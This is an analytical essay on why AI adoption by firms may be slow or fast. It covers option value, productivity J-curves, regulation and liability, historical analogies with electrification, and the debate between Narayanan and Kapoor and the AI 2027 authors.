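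Adoption by firm size gives a rough test of how much cost limits AI use. In Britain, use ranges from 28% of firms with fewer than ten employees to 49% of those with at least 250, as we would expect if adopting AI had a fixed cost. But among adopters, 17% of the smallest firms use AI extensively, compared with 9% of the largest. If the cost of integration were the main limit on depth of use, large firms should also use it more extensively. The comparison is imperfect because a sole trader who uses a chatbot all day counts as an extensive user, and many large firms did not know how to answer. Still, the fixed cost of basic use seems to have become low for small firms.

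### The value of waiting

A firm may sensibly delay an investment it expects to profit from. Suppose that integrating AI costs 100, which the firm can't recover. The gain will be either 30 or 5 a year forever, with equal odds, and the firm will learn which in a year, whether or not it invests. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, the present value of the gains is ten times the yearly amount, or 300 in the good case and 50 in the bad one.

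If the firm adopts now, the gain is worth 175 on average, or 75 after the cost of 100. If it waits a year, it will invest only if the news is good, so it has a one-half chance of making 300 − 100 = 200. That expected profit of 100 is worth 100 / 1.1 = 90.9 today. Waiting is better by 15.9, even though adopting now is profitable on average.

This difference is the option value of waiting. Waiting a year makes the good outcome less valuable, which costs the firm 9.1 on average, but it also lets the firm avoid a loss of 50 in the bad case, which is worth 25 on average.

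The result depends on the firm losing its money if the investment fails. If the firm could undo the integration after a year and get its full 100 back, adopting now would be worth 97.7, more than waiting. It would have to recover at least 85 for adopting now to be the better choice. A chatbot subscription that a firm can cancel every month is close to fully reversible, unlike a rebuilt claims department. This may be one reason many firms use AI a little but few have reorganised around it.

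The example also assumes that the firm learns the answer without doing anything. In practice, it would have to learn from other firms or run its own trial. A trial that takes a year and gives a clear answer is better for the firm than adopting at once if the trial costs less than 15.9. Learning from other firms is cheaper, but if every firm waits for the others, none of them will learn the answer.

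A firm also cannot yet tell from other firms' results whether its own gain from AI would be large or small. According to Ingham, half of the British businesses that had adopted AI reported higher productivity, but described the increase as modest. AI had no immediate effect on costs for 64%, while 24% saw a reduction and 9% an increase.

Waiting becomes less attractive, though, the longer the answer takes to arrive. If it took three years in the example, waiting would be worth 75.1, almost exactly as much as adopting now. If it took four, the firm would do better to adopt now despite the uncertainty. With these numbers, uncertainty about returns can justify a delay of up to about three years.

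#### How falling costs add to the delay

Now suppose the firm expects integration to cost 80 next year instead of 100. Waiting is then worth (300 − 80) / 2 / 1.1 = 100, and its advantage over adopting now rises from 15.9 to 25. Fast progress in AI can therefore delay adoption if it leads firms to expect lower integration costs.

A firm can have reason to wait even without any uncertainty. Suppose it knows it will gain 17.5 a year, the average in the earlier example. For each year it waits, it loses 17.5 but saves a year's interest on the integration cost, plus any fall in that cost. The table shows the best time to adopt if the cost starts at 100 and falls by the same percentage every year.

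| Yearly fall in integration cost | Best time to adopt | What the plan is worth today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% or 5% | Now | 75.0 |
| 10% | In 2 years | 77.7 |
| 20% | In 3 years | 93.0 |
| 30% | In 3 years | 105.7 |
| 50% | In 2 years | 124.0 |
| 90% | In 1 year | 150.0 |

Firms delay adoption longest when costs fall moderately fast. If costs fall slowly, a firm gains little by waiting. If they collapse, most of the saving arrives within a year or two, and the firm has no reason to wait for the rest.

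A firm has reason to wait much longer before adopting less valuable uses. If costs fall by 20% a year, a use that gains the firm only 5 a year first becomes profitable in year 4, but the firm does best to wait until year 9. Waiting for lower costs is therefore unlikely to delay the most valuable uses of AI by more than a few years, but could delay marginal ones by about a decade.

The calculation leaves out competition. If a rival that adopts first would take customers worth more than the option value, the firm should not wait. The calculation also assumes that the firm decides only once. When a much better model comes out every few months, a manager can always find a new reason to wait another year, a mistake the calculation does not prevent.

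Gradual adoption can also be best for society as a whole when a technology might turn out to be dangerous, according to work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that Yu and colleagues summarise. If every sector adopts at once and a disaster follows, many of them cannot escape the damage. If a few sectors adopt first, the others can learn from them, and each year without a disaster makes it more reasonable for the next sector to follow. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up, and it should be slower still if the technology improves quickly and the possible damage is large. But this is the best path for society, and a firm that does not bear the damage itself has less reason to hold back.

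### The productivity J-curve

After a firm decides to adopt AI, its results may get worse before they get better. A firm with 100 employees who each produce goods worth 100 a year might move five of them to cleaning up data and rewriting procedures for AI. Output would fall from 10,000 to 9,500, and output per employee from 100 to 95. Two years later, with the new system working and the five back in their old jobs, output per employee would rise to 115. On a chart, the dip and later rise look roughly like the letter J.

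Part of the dip comes from how output is measured. During those two years, the five employees produced valuable usable data and better procedures, but accounts and national statistics mostly do not count these as output. If they counted them at cost, productivity would have stayed at 100. Another part is a real loss, because people make mistakes while they learn a new system, and old and new procedures interfere with each other. McElheran says that a firm that changes one part of a system has to change the rest at the same pace, or things "come unglued".

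The J-curve slows adoption because the costs are certain and come before the gains, which are uncertain. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit has a reason to leave the project to a successor. Halfway through, a successful project looks much like a failed one, so other firms waiting for evidence see the dip and conclude that they were right to wait.

Yu and colleagues looked for this pattern in 510 companies that belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large US listed firms, between 2016 and 2025. They extracted every passage about AI from the companies' annual reports to the US securities regulator, which must not contain materially false statements. A language model then gave each company a score from 1 to 5 for each year:

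- 1: no sign that the company uses AI
- 2: exploration
- 3: a pilot, with AI in some products or processes
- 4: use in production, with explicit financial expectations
- 5: deep integration across the business

In 2025, 11% of the companies had reached deep integration and another 10% used AI in production, up from a combined 5% in 2022. About two thirds of them were technology companies.

Outside the technology sector, profits follow a J-curve as companies adopt AI. The study compared each company with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected all companies in a given year. Net profit margins (profit as a share of sales) were 2.7 percentage points lower in the pilot stage than before adoption, a large drop for companies whose average margin is about 12%. Margins were 2.4 points higher in production use, which is not statistically significant, and 12.6 points higher with deep integration.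 Technology companies showed no initial drop in margins.

The dip is the less certain part of this result. When the researchers allowed for changes that affected each sector in each year, the dip shrank to 1.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Without that adjustment, if a poor year for retailers happened to coincide with many AI pilots in retail, the poor results would have looked like an effect of the pilots.

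The later rise remains after this check, but it is suspiciously large. Yu and colleagues count only 19 non-technology companies with deep integration, and the margin of error runs from about 4 to 21 points. Two companies distorted another of their results, on stock market valuations. The scoring may also favour such a finding, because a company gets a 5 only if it describes AI as central to its financial performance, and companies are more likely to write that when their finances are good. Yu and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and that companies which expect to gain most from AI may adopt it most aggressively.

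A J-curve in profits does not imply one in productivity. The study found no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee, the closest it has to a productivity measure. Profits can fall in the pilot stage just because companies pay for cloud computing and AI services out of the year's budget, even if nobody produces less. The study is therefore some evidence that adoption is expensive at first, but very little that a productivity boom will follow.

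Most firms have not started the kind of investment that causes a J-curve. The NC Department of Commerce reports that 63% of AI-using firms in North Carolina had made no operational changes to support it. Only 16% had developed new workflows, and another 16% (which may include some of the same firms) had trained their staff. Firms that have invested nothing in reorganisation cannot be in the dip of the J-curve, which is a popular explanation for why AI has had so little effect on national productivity. Large firms may well have changed more, and they contribute more to output.

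### Prohibition, licensing and unclear liability

Law can slow adoption by forbidding a use of AI, requiring permission for it, or allowing it without settling who pays when something goes wrong.

If the law prohibits a use of AI, a firm has to wait until the law changes, move to a place with different rules or give up, however large the gain would be. The length of the delay depends on politics, and lower costs or better evidence shorten it only if they lead legislators to change the law.

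Under licensing, a firm may use AI once a regulator has approved it, so the firm faces a known cost and a wait. Suppose a state lets an AI prescribe acne creams to new patients without a doctor's visit, and loosens its supervision in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve every prescription. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and from then on reviews only a weekly sample.

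These stages depend on the number of patients rather than years, so a service with ten patients a day would reach the last stage in 50 days. If a physician needs five minutes for each case, checking all 500 takes about 42 hours of the physician's time, which a company can easily afford. This arrangement gives the state evidence and the company a clear route to working almost unsupervised.

The same method would take longer for riskier drugs. If physicians check 500 cases and find no serious error, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 500, or 0.6%. That may be low enough for acne cream. If even one serious error in 10,000 patients would be too many, they would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error. A company may also have to repeat the process for each new condition and in each state. Licensing can therefore delay one product by months and a whole field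 by many years, depending on how many separate approvals are needed and whether regulators accept each other's evidence.

Unclear liability is harder to plan for. Suppose a bank could save $2 million a year by letting an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, make payments for its business customers. The bank knows from a trial that the agent sends some payments to the wrong account and that refunds would cost $500,000 a year, which leaves a gain of $1.5 million. But a court or regulator might also decide that the bank should never have trusted the agent, and order it to pay $50 million. The agent is worth using only if the chance of this is below 3% a year, since at 3% the expected loss equals the $1.5 million gain. The bank can't learn from a trial whether the true chance is above or below that level.

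Banks already know what happens when a clerk makes a mistake, because courts, regulators and insurers have dealt with many such cases. A clerk makes mistakes one at a time, but a faulty agent could repeat the same mistake in thousands of accounts before anyone notices. The possible loss grows as a bank uses agents more deeply, so it has a reason to keep them in small trials even after they have worked well. Yu and colleagues found that in 2025, 85% of S&P 500 banks were in the pilot stage, 8% used AI in production and none had integrated it deeply, while 70% of software and services companies had. This fits a fear of liability, but the study did not examine the reasons, and old computer systems or strict supervision could also explain it.

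Any clear rule would help the bank decide, even a strict one. If the law made banks pay for all direct losses and nothing more, the agent in the example would be profitable. If developers had to pay instead, it would be more profitable for the bank, at least until developers raised their prices. Without a rule, the bank has a reason to wait, like the firm that waits for news. But courts settle such questions only after someone has used an agent, caused a loss and been sued. Every bank would prefer a competitor to go first, so the question may stay unsettled.

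Surveys suggest that law matters most to firms that already use AI or are close to using it. In another YouGov survey of British businesses, 42% of adopters saw legal risks. *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) reports that many small US firms interested in AI faced barriers, including policy and regulatory limits. Concerns about privacy and security, which half of the firms without plans in the YouGov survey named, are also partly legal, because a firm that leaks customers' data may have broken the law. But all of these surveys count each firm equally, whatever its size. If the strictest rules apply to a few large industries, such as health care and finance, law could hold back a much larger share of the economy's output than the share of firms that report it as a problem.

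## The argument that barriers will keep the impact slow

A single firm may have good reasons to put off AI for a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economy as a whole to take decades. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes this as the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and presents it as part of a worldview. The economic part can still be written as five premises:

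1. AI changes the economy when people use it, not when developers make it more capable.
2. A new capability passes through four stages on its way to wide use, and something limits the speed of each stage.
3. The tightest limits lie outside the AI system, in organisations, in law and in the need to learn from real use.
4. More capable AI therefore does not remove them.
5. Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, took decades to change the economy.

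They conclude that AI's impact will also unfold over decades, even if capabilities improve quickly.

Only the premise about history specifies how long the process takes, so someone could accept the other four and expect it to take eight years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. That description fits the first two premises, but the other three could easily be false.

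### Impact comes from use

Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. He and his colleagues answered the essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They think hours of use are a poor measure of importance. For example, the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a list of tariffs from a chatbot in one session. In their scenario, AI matters mainly because AI labs, governments and armed forces use it.

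Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to reply to the response point by point, because they feel it mostly doesn't address their argument. The premise still holds, since a researcher at an AI lab who works with AI is using it. But the objection weakens the assumption that most firms must use AI before its impact is large. Suppose AI helps ten laboratories invent a battery that costs half as much. Carmakers would then benefit from AI by buying the batteries, without adopting AI themselves.

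Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, call AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question. They compare earlier inventions, including the light bulb and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The microscope helped scientists make further discoveries, which improved the health of people who never looked through one. If AI is like the microscope, surveys of how many firms use it will miss much of its effect. But a discovery made with AI, such as a cheaper battery, would still face its own barriers, because it would need factories, safety tests and buyers.

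### Each stage has a speed limit

Narayanan's slides list the limits he sees at each stage.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Herding, as researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | The last mile of adapting a model to a task, and the gap between capability and reliability |
| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Learning curves and safety |
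| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Alexander and his colleagues reply that people can use general chatbots without much of this process. A hospital that buys a specialised prediction tool has to hold meetings, pay the developer, connect the tool to its systems and train its doctors, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion can just open ChatGPT. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and it thinks most of this use happened without their institutions' involvement.

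Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey which found that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. A majority used AI in some way, but that included software that transcribes dictated notes. The gap between this 12% and the 76% in the other survey may come mostly from how the surveys defined use.

Even the higher figure would only show that doctors can skip their hospital's purchasing process. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT may treat the patient better, but the hospital still employs the same staff and runs the same appointments. The adaptation stage, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest changes, has not begun.

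AI developers also act as if the later stages matter. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work with farmers on personalised advice about pesticides. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI companies are reluctantly accepting that they have to foster adoption, instead of counting on superintelligence to remove the barriers.

Reliability is another reason some products spread sooner than others. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says he finds AI research tools more useful than agents that shop on the web. A research tool only writes a report, which its user can check, while a shopping agent takes actions that cost money when they go wrong.

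### The tightest limits lie outside the AI system

Part of the evidence for this premise comes from about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most of the organisations relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and that none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. They consider safety a major reason, because complex models are harder to test in advance. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms.

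The sepsis tool is weaker evidence than it seems, because the obstacle was the tool's own poor quality, and a better tool would remove it. A hospital that rejects a bad tool isn't being slow. The case does support the need to learn from real use, since the tool's faults came to light only in hospitals.

Alexander and his colleagues regard these 50 uses as a relic of the 2010s, when prediction tools were among the few things AI seemed good for. They also argue that the boldest organisations will determine the speed of adoption, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious ones. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, makes the argument they would likely give in reply, that existing law, new regulation, customers' preferences and fear of liability will hold back bold firms too. Which side is right probably varies by sector, since a cautious insurer can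 lose customers to a bolder one but a criminal court has no competitors.

Radiology is a better example for Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. According to Narayanan's slides, forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, and they apparently don't base this on any identified skill at which radiologists beat AI. Something other than measured capability must be keeping radiologists employed. It could be law or liability, which would support the premise, or some part of the job that the tests leave out, which would be another limit of the AI itself.

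#### Learning from real use

Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, while the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without harming anyone, but developers could put cars into harder traffic only after they had driven safely in easier traffic. Alexander and his colleagues reply that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. They conclude that the cars took two decades because current AI needs so much data, an amount that may fall.

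This reply works well for learning to drive, but less well for proving that a car is safe. Traffic accidents kill roughly one person for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. To be 95% confident that a self-driving car is no worse, its developer would need about 300 million miles without a death, however quickly the car learned. If each car covered 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 500 would take 12 years and a fleet of 10,000 about seven months. The need for proof therefore does cause delay, but the length of the delay depends heavily on how many cars the authorities allow on the road.

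### Better AI does not remove the limits

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI cannot overcome external limits by improving its own technical design. For example, if a new drug takes three years to discover and nine years to test and approve, AI that makes discovery ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 9.3. Making discovery a hundred times faster saves only another 14 weeks.

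The calculation assumes that AI speeds up only the first step. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas firms had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project goes further and suggests that AI labs could use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI can learn to do everything that people can do, including managing other AIs. He sees no reason why it couldn't, since developers can pay people for recordings of how they do a task and train the next model on them.

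Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to go on deciding what AI should do and checking that it does it. Firms that removed people from this work would save time, but they would understand less of what their systems were doing and make more expensive mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect market forces, with help from regulation, to keep people in control. *Lab vs. Life* points out that keeping people in control is partly a choice, and that more capable AI would make the alternative more tempting. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even AI with human-level general abilities would not necessarily lead to a bureaucracy without people.

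The premise is too strong as a general claim. Cleaning up old records, rewriting procedures and testing software are office work, and an AI that is good at office work could do much of it. But a trial that has to follow patients for five years will take five years however good the AI is, unless regulators accept a different kind of evidence. Changes in the law depend on politicians and voters. Better AI should therefore remove some barriers quickly and leave others almost unchanged, and its economic impact depends on which barriers hold back the most output.

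### Why factories took decades to gain from electric motors

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* repeats their point that for nearly 40 years afterwards, electric generators were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* says electric motors transformed factories about 50 years after the motors were invented.

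The standard explanation comes from the economist Paul David. He published *The Dynamo and the Computer* in 1990, when economists were asking why computers had done so little for productivity. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of his paper, David concluded that major technologies raise productivity only after decades of reorganisation.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand where the shaft could drive them, even if that meant moving materials back and forth across the building. The entire shaft turned even when only one machine was in use.

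*AI Is Our Electricity Moment* (Bajarin, 2025) describes how the first factories to adopt electricity replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and wondered why so little changed. They kept the shafts, belts and layout, so they saved little more than some fuel. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own small motor. Managers could then place machines in the order of the work, switch them on only when needed, and move production into lighter, single-story buildings. They also had to change workers' jobs and training, and nobody knew in advance which arrangements would work.

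Owners with a working steam engine and a solid four-storey building would have had to scrap both to get the full benefit, so many sensibly waited until the old plant wore out. Fast-growing industries that were building new factories anyway tended to switch first.

The story fits the premise well, since better motors alone would not have rearranged the machines. But reorganisation did not cause all of the delay. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a website about David's paper, electricity barely registered in national figures two decades after Edison's first stations. David reports that in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They reached about half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity grew rapidly in the decade that followed. So for the first twenty years, most factories had no electric motors to reorganise around.

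Roughly half of the forty-year delay passed while utilities built power stations and electricity became cheap enough for factories to use widely. AI developers can skip most of that period, because customers already have computers and internet connections. Narayanan and Kapoor think instant deployment has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. But on David's figures, it might cut the delay from forty years to about twenty, if firms reorganise around AI as slowly as they did around electric motors.

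### Whether technologies now spread faster

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies. A forecast for AI based on that average would therefore probably be too slow.

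However, this lag measures when a technology arrives in a country, not when most of its firms depend on it. Comin and Martí Mestieri found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) that poor countries had caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but had fallen further behind in how intensively they used them. So a technology that arrives sooner may not come into intensive use any faster. Surveys of AI similarly show rapid adoption but shallow use.

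Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, argues that society is harder to change than it was during earlier technological revolutions, and that the AI revolution could take a century. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise stress that AI is entering a highly regulated world. A hospital in 2026 needs much more permission to reorganize care than a factory owner in 1900 needed to rearrange machines. We can't tell from the historical record whether more regulation or better communications will have the larger effect on the speed of adoption.

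### Whether AI belongs in the same class as electricity

A forecast from past cases depends on which cases we choose. If AI belongs with steam engines, electric motors and computers, the natural guess is that its economic impact will take decades. But this reference class is small, and it may be biased because people call a technology "general-purpose" after it has changed many industries, and they pay most attention to surprisingly long delays.

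Alexander and his colleagues instead say a firm can fit AI into its work almost as easily as a lawyer consults a paralegal, because AI is very general and in some ways similar to people. Firms regularly hire staff without rebuilding their offices. The comparison is partly accurate now, since anyone can ask a chatbot a question, but few firms can give one a paralegal's whole job. If it becomes fully accurate, we will learn little about AI from the history of motors.

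A technology's early effects can also be a poor guide to its later ones. When American railways spread, the number of horses at first increased, because trains carried goods over long distances but not the last few miles to farms and houses. Roots of Progress quotes an 1860 agricultural census on the "extraordinary increase" in horses. Engines eventually replaced them. Stable employment in the first years of AI would likewise be compatible with both a slow transition and a fast one that has barely begun.

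The electricity comparison is a reasonable starting point for AI that firms use as a tool. It becomes a worse guide the more AI can do the work of reorganising firms, because electric motors could not do that work.

### Cowen's separate case for a slow take-off

The economist Tyler Cowen also expects a slow impact, but he relies less on the stages of diffusion. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he is optimistic about the technology itself and guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. He seems to have kept this estimate as models improved. *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), a post about a talk of his, gives a rise in annual growth from about 2% to about 2.5%.

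An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would make output 5% higher after ten years than it would have been without AI, and 16% higher after thirty. The ten-year gain is more than twice Acemoglu's estimate, but this growth is still very far from explosive.

One of Cowen's arguments is based on cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a growing share of spending. If productivity rises by 10% a year in the fifth of the economy that uses AI well, and by 1% elsewhere, overall growth is 2.8%. If goods from the fast sector then become so cheap that its share of spending falls to a tenth, growth drops to 1.9%, even though AI is working as well as before. Cowen thinks that government and heavily subsidised sectors, which already make up much of the American economy, will be slow to use AI effectively.

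Cowen's other main argument is that people become the bottleneck when they work with very capable AI. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the rate of approval still limits how many reach patients. He uses the O-ring model, in which the worst performer determines what the whole team can produce. If a lawyer needs two hours to check a contract, an AI that drafts it in one second is hardly more useful than one that takes a minute. In *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he says that weaknesses elsewhere, such as energy constraints, regulation or "human stupidity", matter more as AI gets stronger.

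This argument holds as long as the lawyer has to check the contract. If firms and courts came to trust unchecked contracts, the bottleneck would disappear suddenly, and much of the delayed gain would arrive at the same time. Cowen makes an exception for specialised calculations in which the AI doesn't need to work with people, so his argument depends on such exceptions staying rare.

Cowen also observes that American growth has stayed close to 2% a year through enormous technological change, which he admits he cannot fully explain. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of 30% growth. But growth sped up during the Industrial Revolution after centuries of near-stagnation, so long-run growth rates can change. He adds that market prices in early 2025 did not point to a rapid transformation, though those prices reflect what investors believed at the time, and they could have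 been wrong.

Cowen expects AI to spread faster than electricity, which he says arguably took up to forty years. His argument does not depend on adoption being that slow, because the bottlenecks he describes could keep growth low even if every firm adopted AI within ten years.

### Self-improving AI and the 2026 restatement

The AI Futures Project thinks its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI more capable. In 2025 it expected this process to begin within two to ten years and to produce AI that would make most arguments about barriers irrelevant.

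Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the AI community was nowhere near recursive self-improvement, and that it would not lead to superintelligence even if it happened, because the external bottlenecks would remain. But they concede in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves such self-improvement. They think that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

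The concession conflicts with their premise that better AI does not remove the limits. If they were certain of that premise, self-improvement would give them no reason to doubt their conclusion, so they evidently see some chance that sufficiently capable AI would get past barriers that have stopped every earlier technology.

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues restated the view when they announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They argue that AI's potential to transform society and the bottlenecks are both real. They criticise people who think superintelligence will remove every bottleneck, a view they attribute to many AI chief executives, and people who treat existing organisations and professions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

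The central economic claim has not changed, but two other things have, at least in emphasis.

Self-improvement was once a footnote in their research agenda and is now the first item. They now test whether AI agents can do open-ended research, which has no simple check for whether the result is good. In their first tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, which makes sense because one round of rejections is weak evidence about the next generation of agents.

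They also now treat barriers more as problems to solve. In response to the objection that clinical trials will delay new drugs, they ask how to make testing faster, for example by replacing some of it with computer simulation. This is not a reversal, because the 2025 essay already combined prediction with advice. But if reform can shorten the delay, how long it lasts depends partly on what governments and firms do. The four theses in the restatement include no estimate in years.

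### What would count against the view

It is hard to say what would refute the normal technology view, partly because its supporters have deliberately made few dated predictions. Alexander and his colleagues complain that they could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability that transformative AI will arrive by a particular year. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that detailed scenarios for 2035 or 2045 only make sense within their critics' worldview, because the future depends on choices people have not yet made. When asked about 2027, they said it would look much like 2025.

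They also reject the evidence many people would naturally look to first, which is how well new models perform. They argue that a disappointing model should not count in favour of their view, or a breakthrough against it, because they already assume rapid progress. This position is consistent, but it means that neither benchmark scores nor new scientific results produced by AI can settle how quickly AI will affect the economy.

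According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would revise his view if a general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would show that developers can skip the slow work of adapting AI to each task, but not that hospitals or insurers can reorganise quickly.

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If it did, that would be evidence against their doubts about superintelligence, but weaker evidence about how fast firms change.

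In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), a joint statement with their *AI 2027* opponents. According to a summary of the statement, both sides expect AI to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029, while its economic impact becomes comparable to the internet's. Moderate growth and patchy reliability over the next two years would therefore be poor evidence for either side.

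A better test would measure how long firms take to reorganise around each new capability once a reliable product exists. If the tightest limits lie outside the AI system, this delay should stay roughly constant as models improve. Suppose insurers took six years to rebuild their claims departments around AI that reads documents, then three years to reorganise around AI that settles whole claims, and then one year for the next capability. If the law and the amount of reorganisation required had not changed much, the shrinking delays would be strong evidence that better AI removes the limits.

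Narayanan and Kapoor want to detect when agents reach the capability thresholds needed for large economic effects. They say crossing those thresholds will test their claims about non-technological barriers much more severely. If agents could reliably do most office work and firms were still organised much the same way ten years later, Alexander's side would have to explain why. If most large firms, including those in regulated industries, had reorganised within three years, the comparison with electricity would have failed.

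## The argument that more capable AI will remove the barriers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that better AI will leave the tightest barriers standing. Their opponents reply that the barriers exist because today's AI is an incomplete worker. Firms spend money on software links, clean data and training to make up for what the AI cannot do by itself. The argument has four premises:

1. Most adoption barriers come from abilities that AI still lacks.
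2. Developers will add these abilities and so produce a drop-in remote worker, an AI that a firm can hire and instruct like a person who works by computer.
3. This AI would learn how the firm works and do its own integration, so the firm would not have to redesign anything.
4. Firms take on human workers quickly, so they would take on this AI at least as quickly.

If all four premises are true, AI could spread through most office work within a few years of the drop-in worker's arrival. The second is a forecast about capabilities, and people who accept the other three disagree widely about when it will come true.

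### The drop-in remote worker

The best-known statement of the argument is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He compared ChatGPT to a person in an isolated box whom you can only text. ChatGPT could not use a computer as an employee does, and it lost track of what it was doing on long tasks. He estimated that people think at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, GPT-4 could use well only a few minutes' worth of tokens, or a few hundred, while a project of several months would take millions.

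Once developers had fixed these weaknesses, he expected that an AI agent would be able to join a company, be onboarded like a new colleague, send messages, use the company's software and complete projects that take a person weeks. He thought such agents could do almost any remote job, and that developers were on course to build them by 2027, with a large margin of error. Sarma and colleagues suggest a similar milestone. They say planners would have to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI completed software projects of several weeks by itself.

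Aschenbrenner also predicted a "sonic boom" in AI's economic value. Firms have to change a lot of procedures and software before they profit from models that come before the drop-in worker. He thought it plausible that these changes would take longer than building the drop-in worker, which would not require them. Firms would then still be making little use of the older models when the drop-in worker arrived, and the value of AI to them would jump.

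If he is right, we should expect AI use to be shallow shortly before a rapid change, as it is in 2026. The normal technology view also predicts shallow use in 2026, so today's adoption figures can't show which of the two is correct.

He makes an exception for medicine and law, where he says regulation or society's choices could easily slow AI down.

### Patel and Amodei on diffusion

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for abilities that the models lack. He describes a dinner with a biologist whose work required deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses why people are useful. He argues that it would not be worthwhile to train a model for the way one laboratory prepares its slides,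 then another for the laboratory's next small task. A human assistant can learn each task from a short explanation, and most jobs involve many such tasks every day.

On this account, AI still lacks the ability to learn on the job. Patel thought it might need another five to ten years to do this as well as people, and he expected artificial general intelligence within a decade or two. He accepts that a human-like AI would spread very quickly, but he does not expect one soon. He may expect a large economic impact at about the same time as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but he thinks adoption will be sudden rather than gradual, as they expect.

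Patel's evidence is the revenue of AI companies. He argues that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. He said actual revenue was four orders of magnitude below that. This was an exaggeration, since Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, alone had revenue of $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. The gap has also shrunk fast. In his 2026 post *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Patel expects Anthropic to end the year with revenue of $100 billion to $150 billion.

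But revenue is a poor test of his claim, because it depends both on what AI can do and on how many firms have worked out how to use it. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft's research division, also starts by observing that the promised disruption has not arrived for most people. It concludes that limits on what AI can do are not the main reason. It argues that most organisations use AI to speed up tasks within procedures designed before AI existed.

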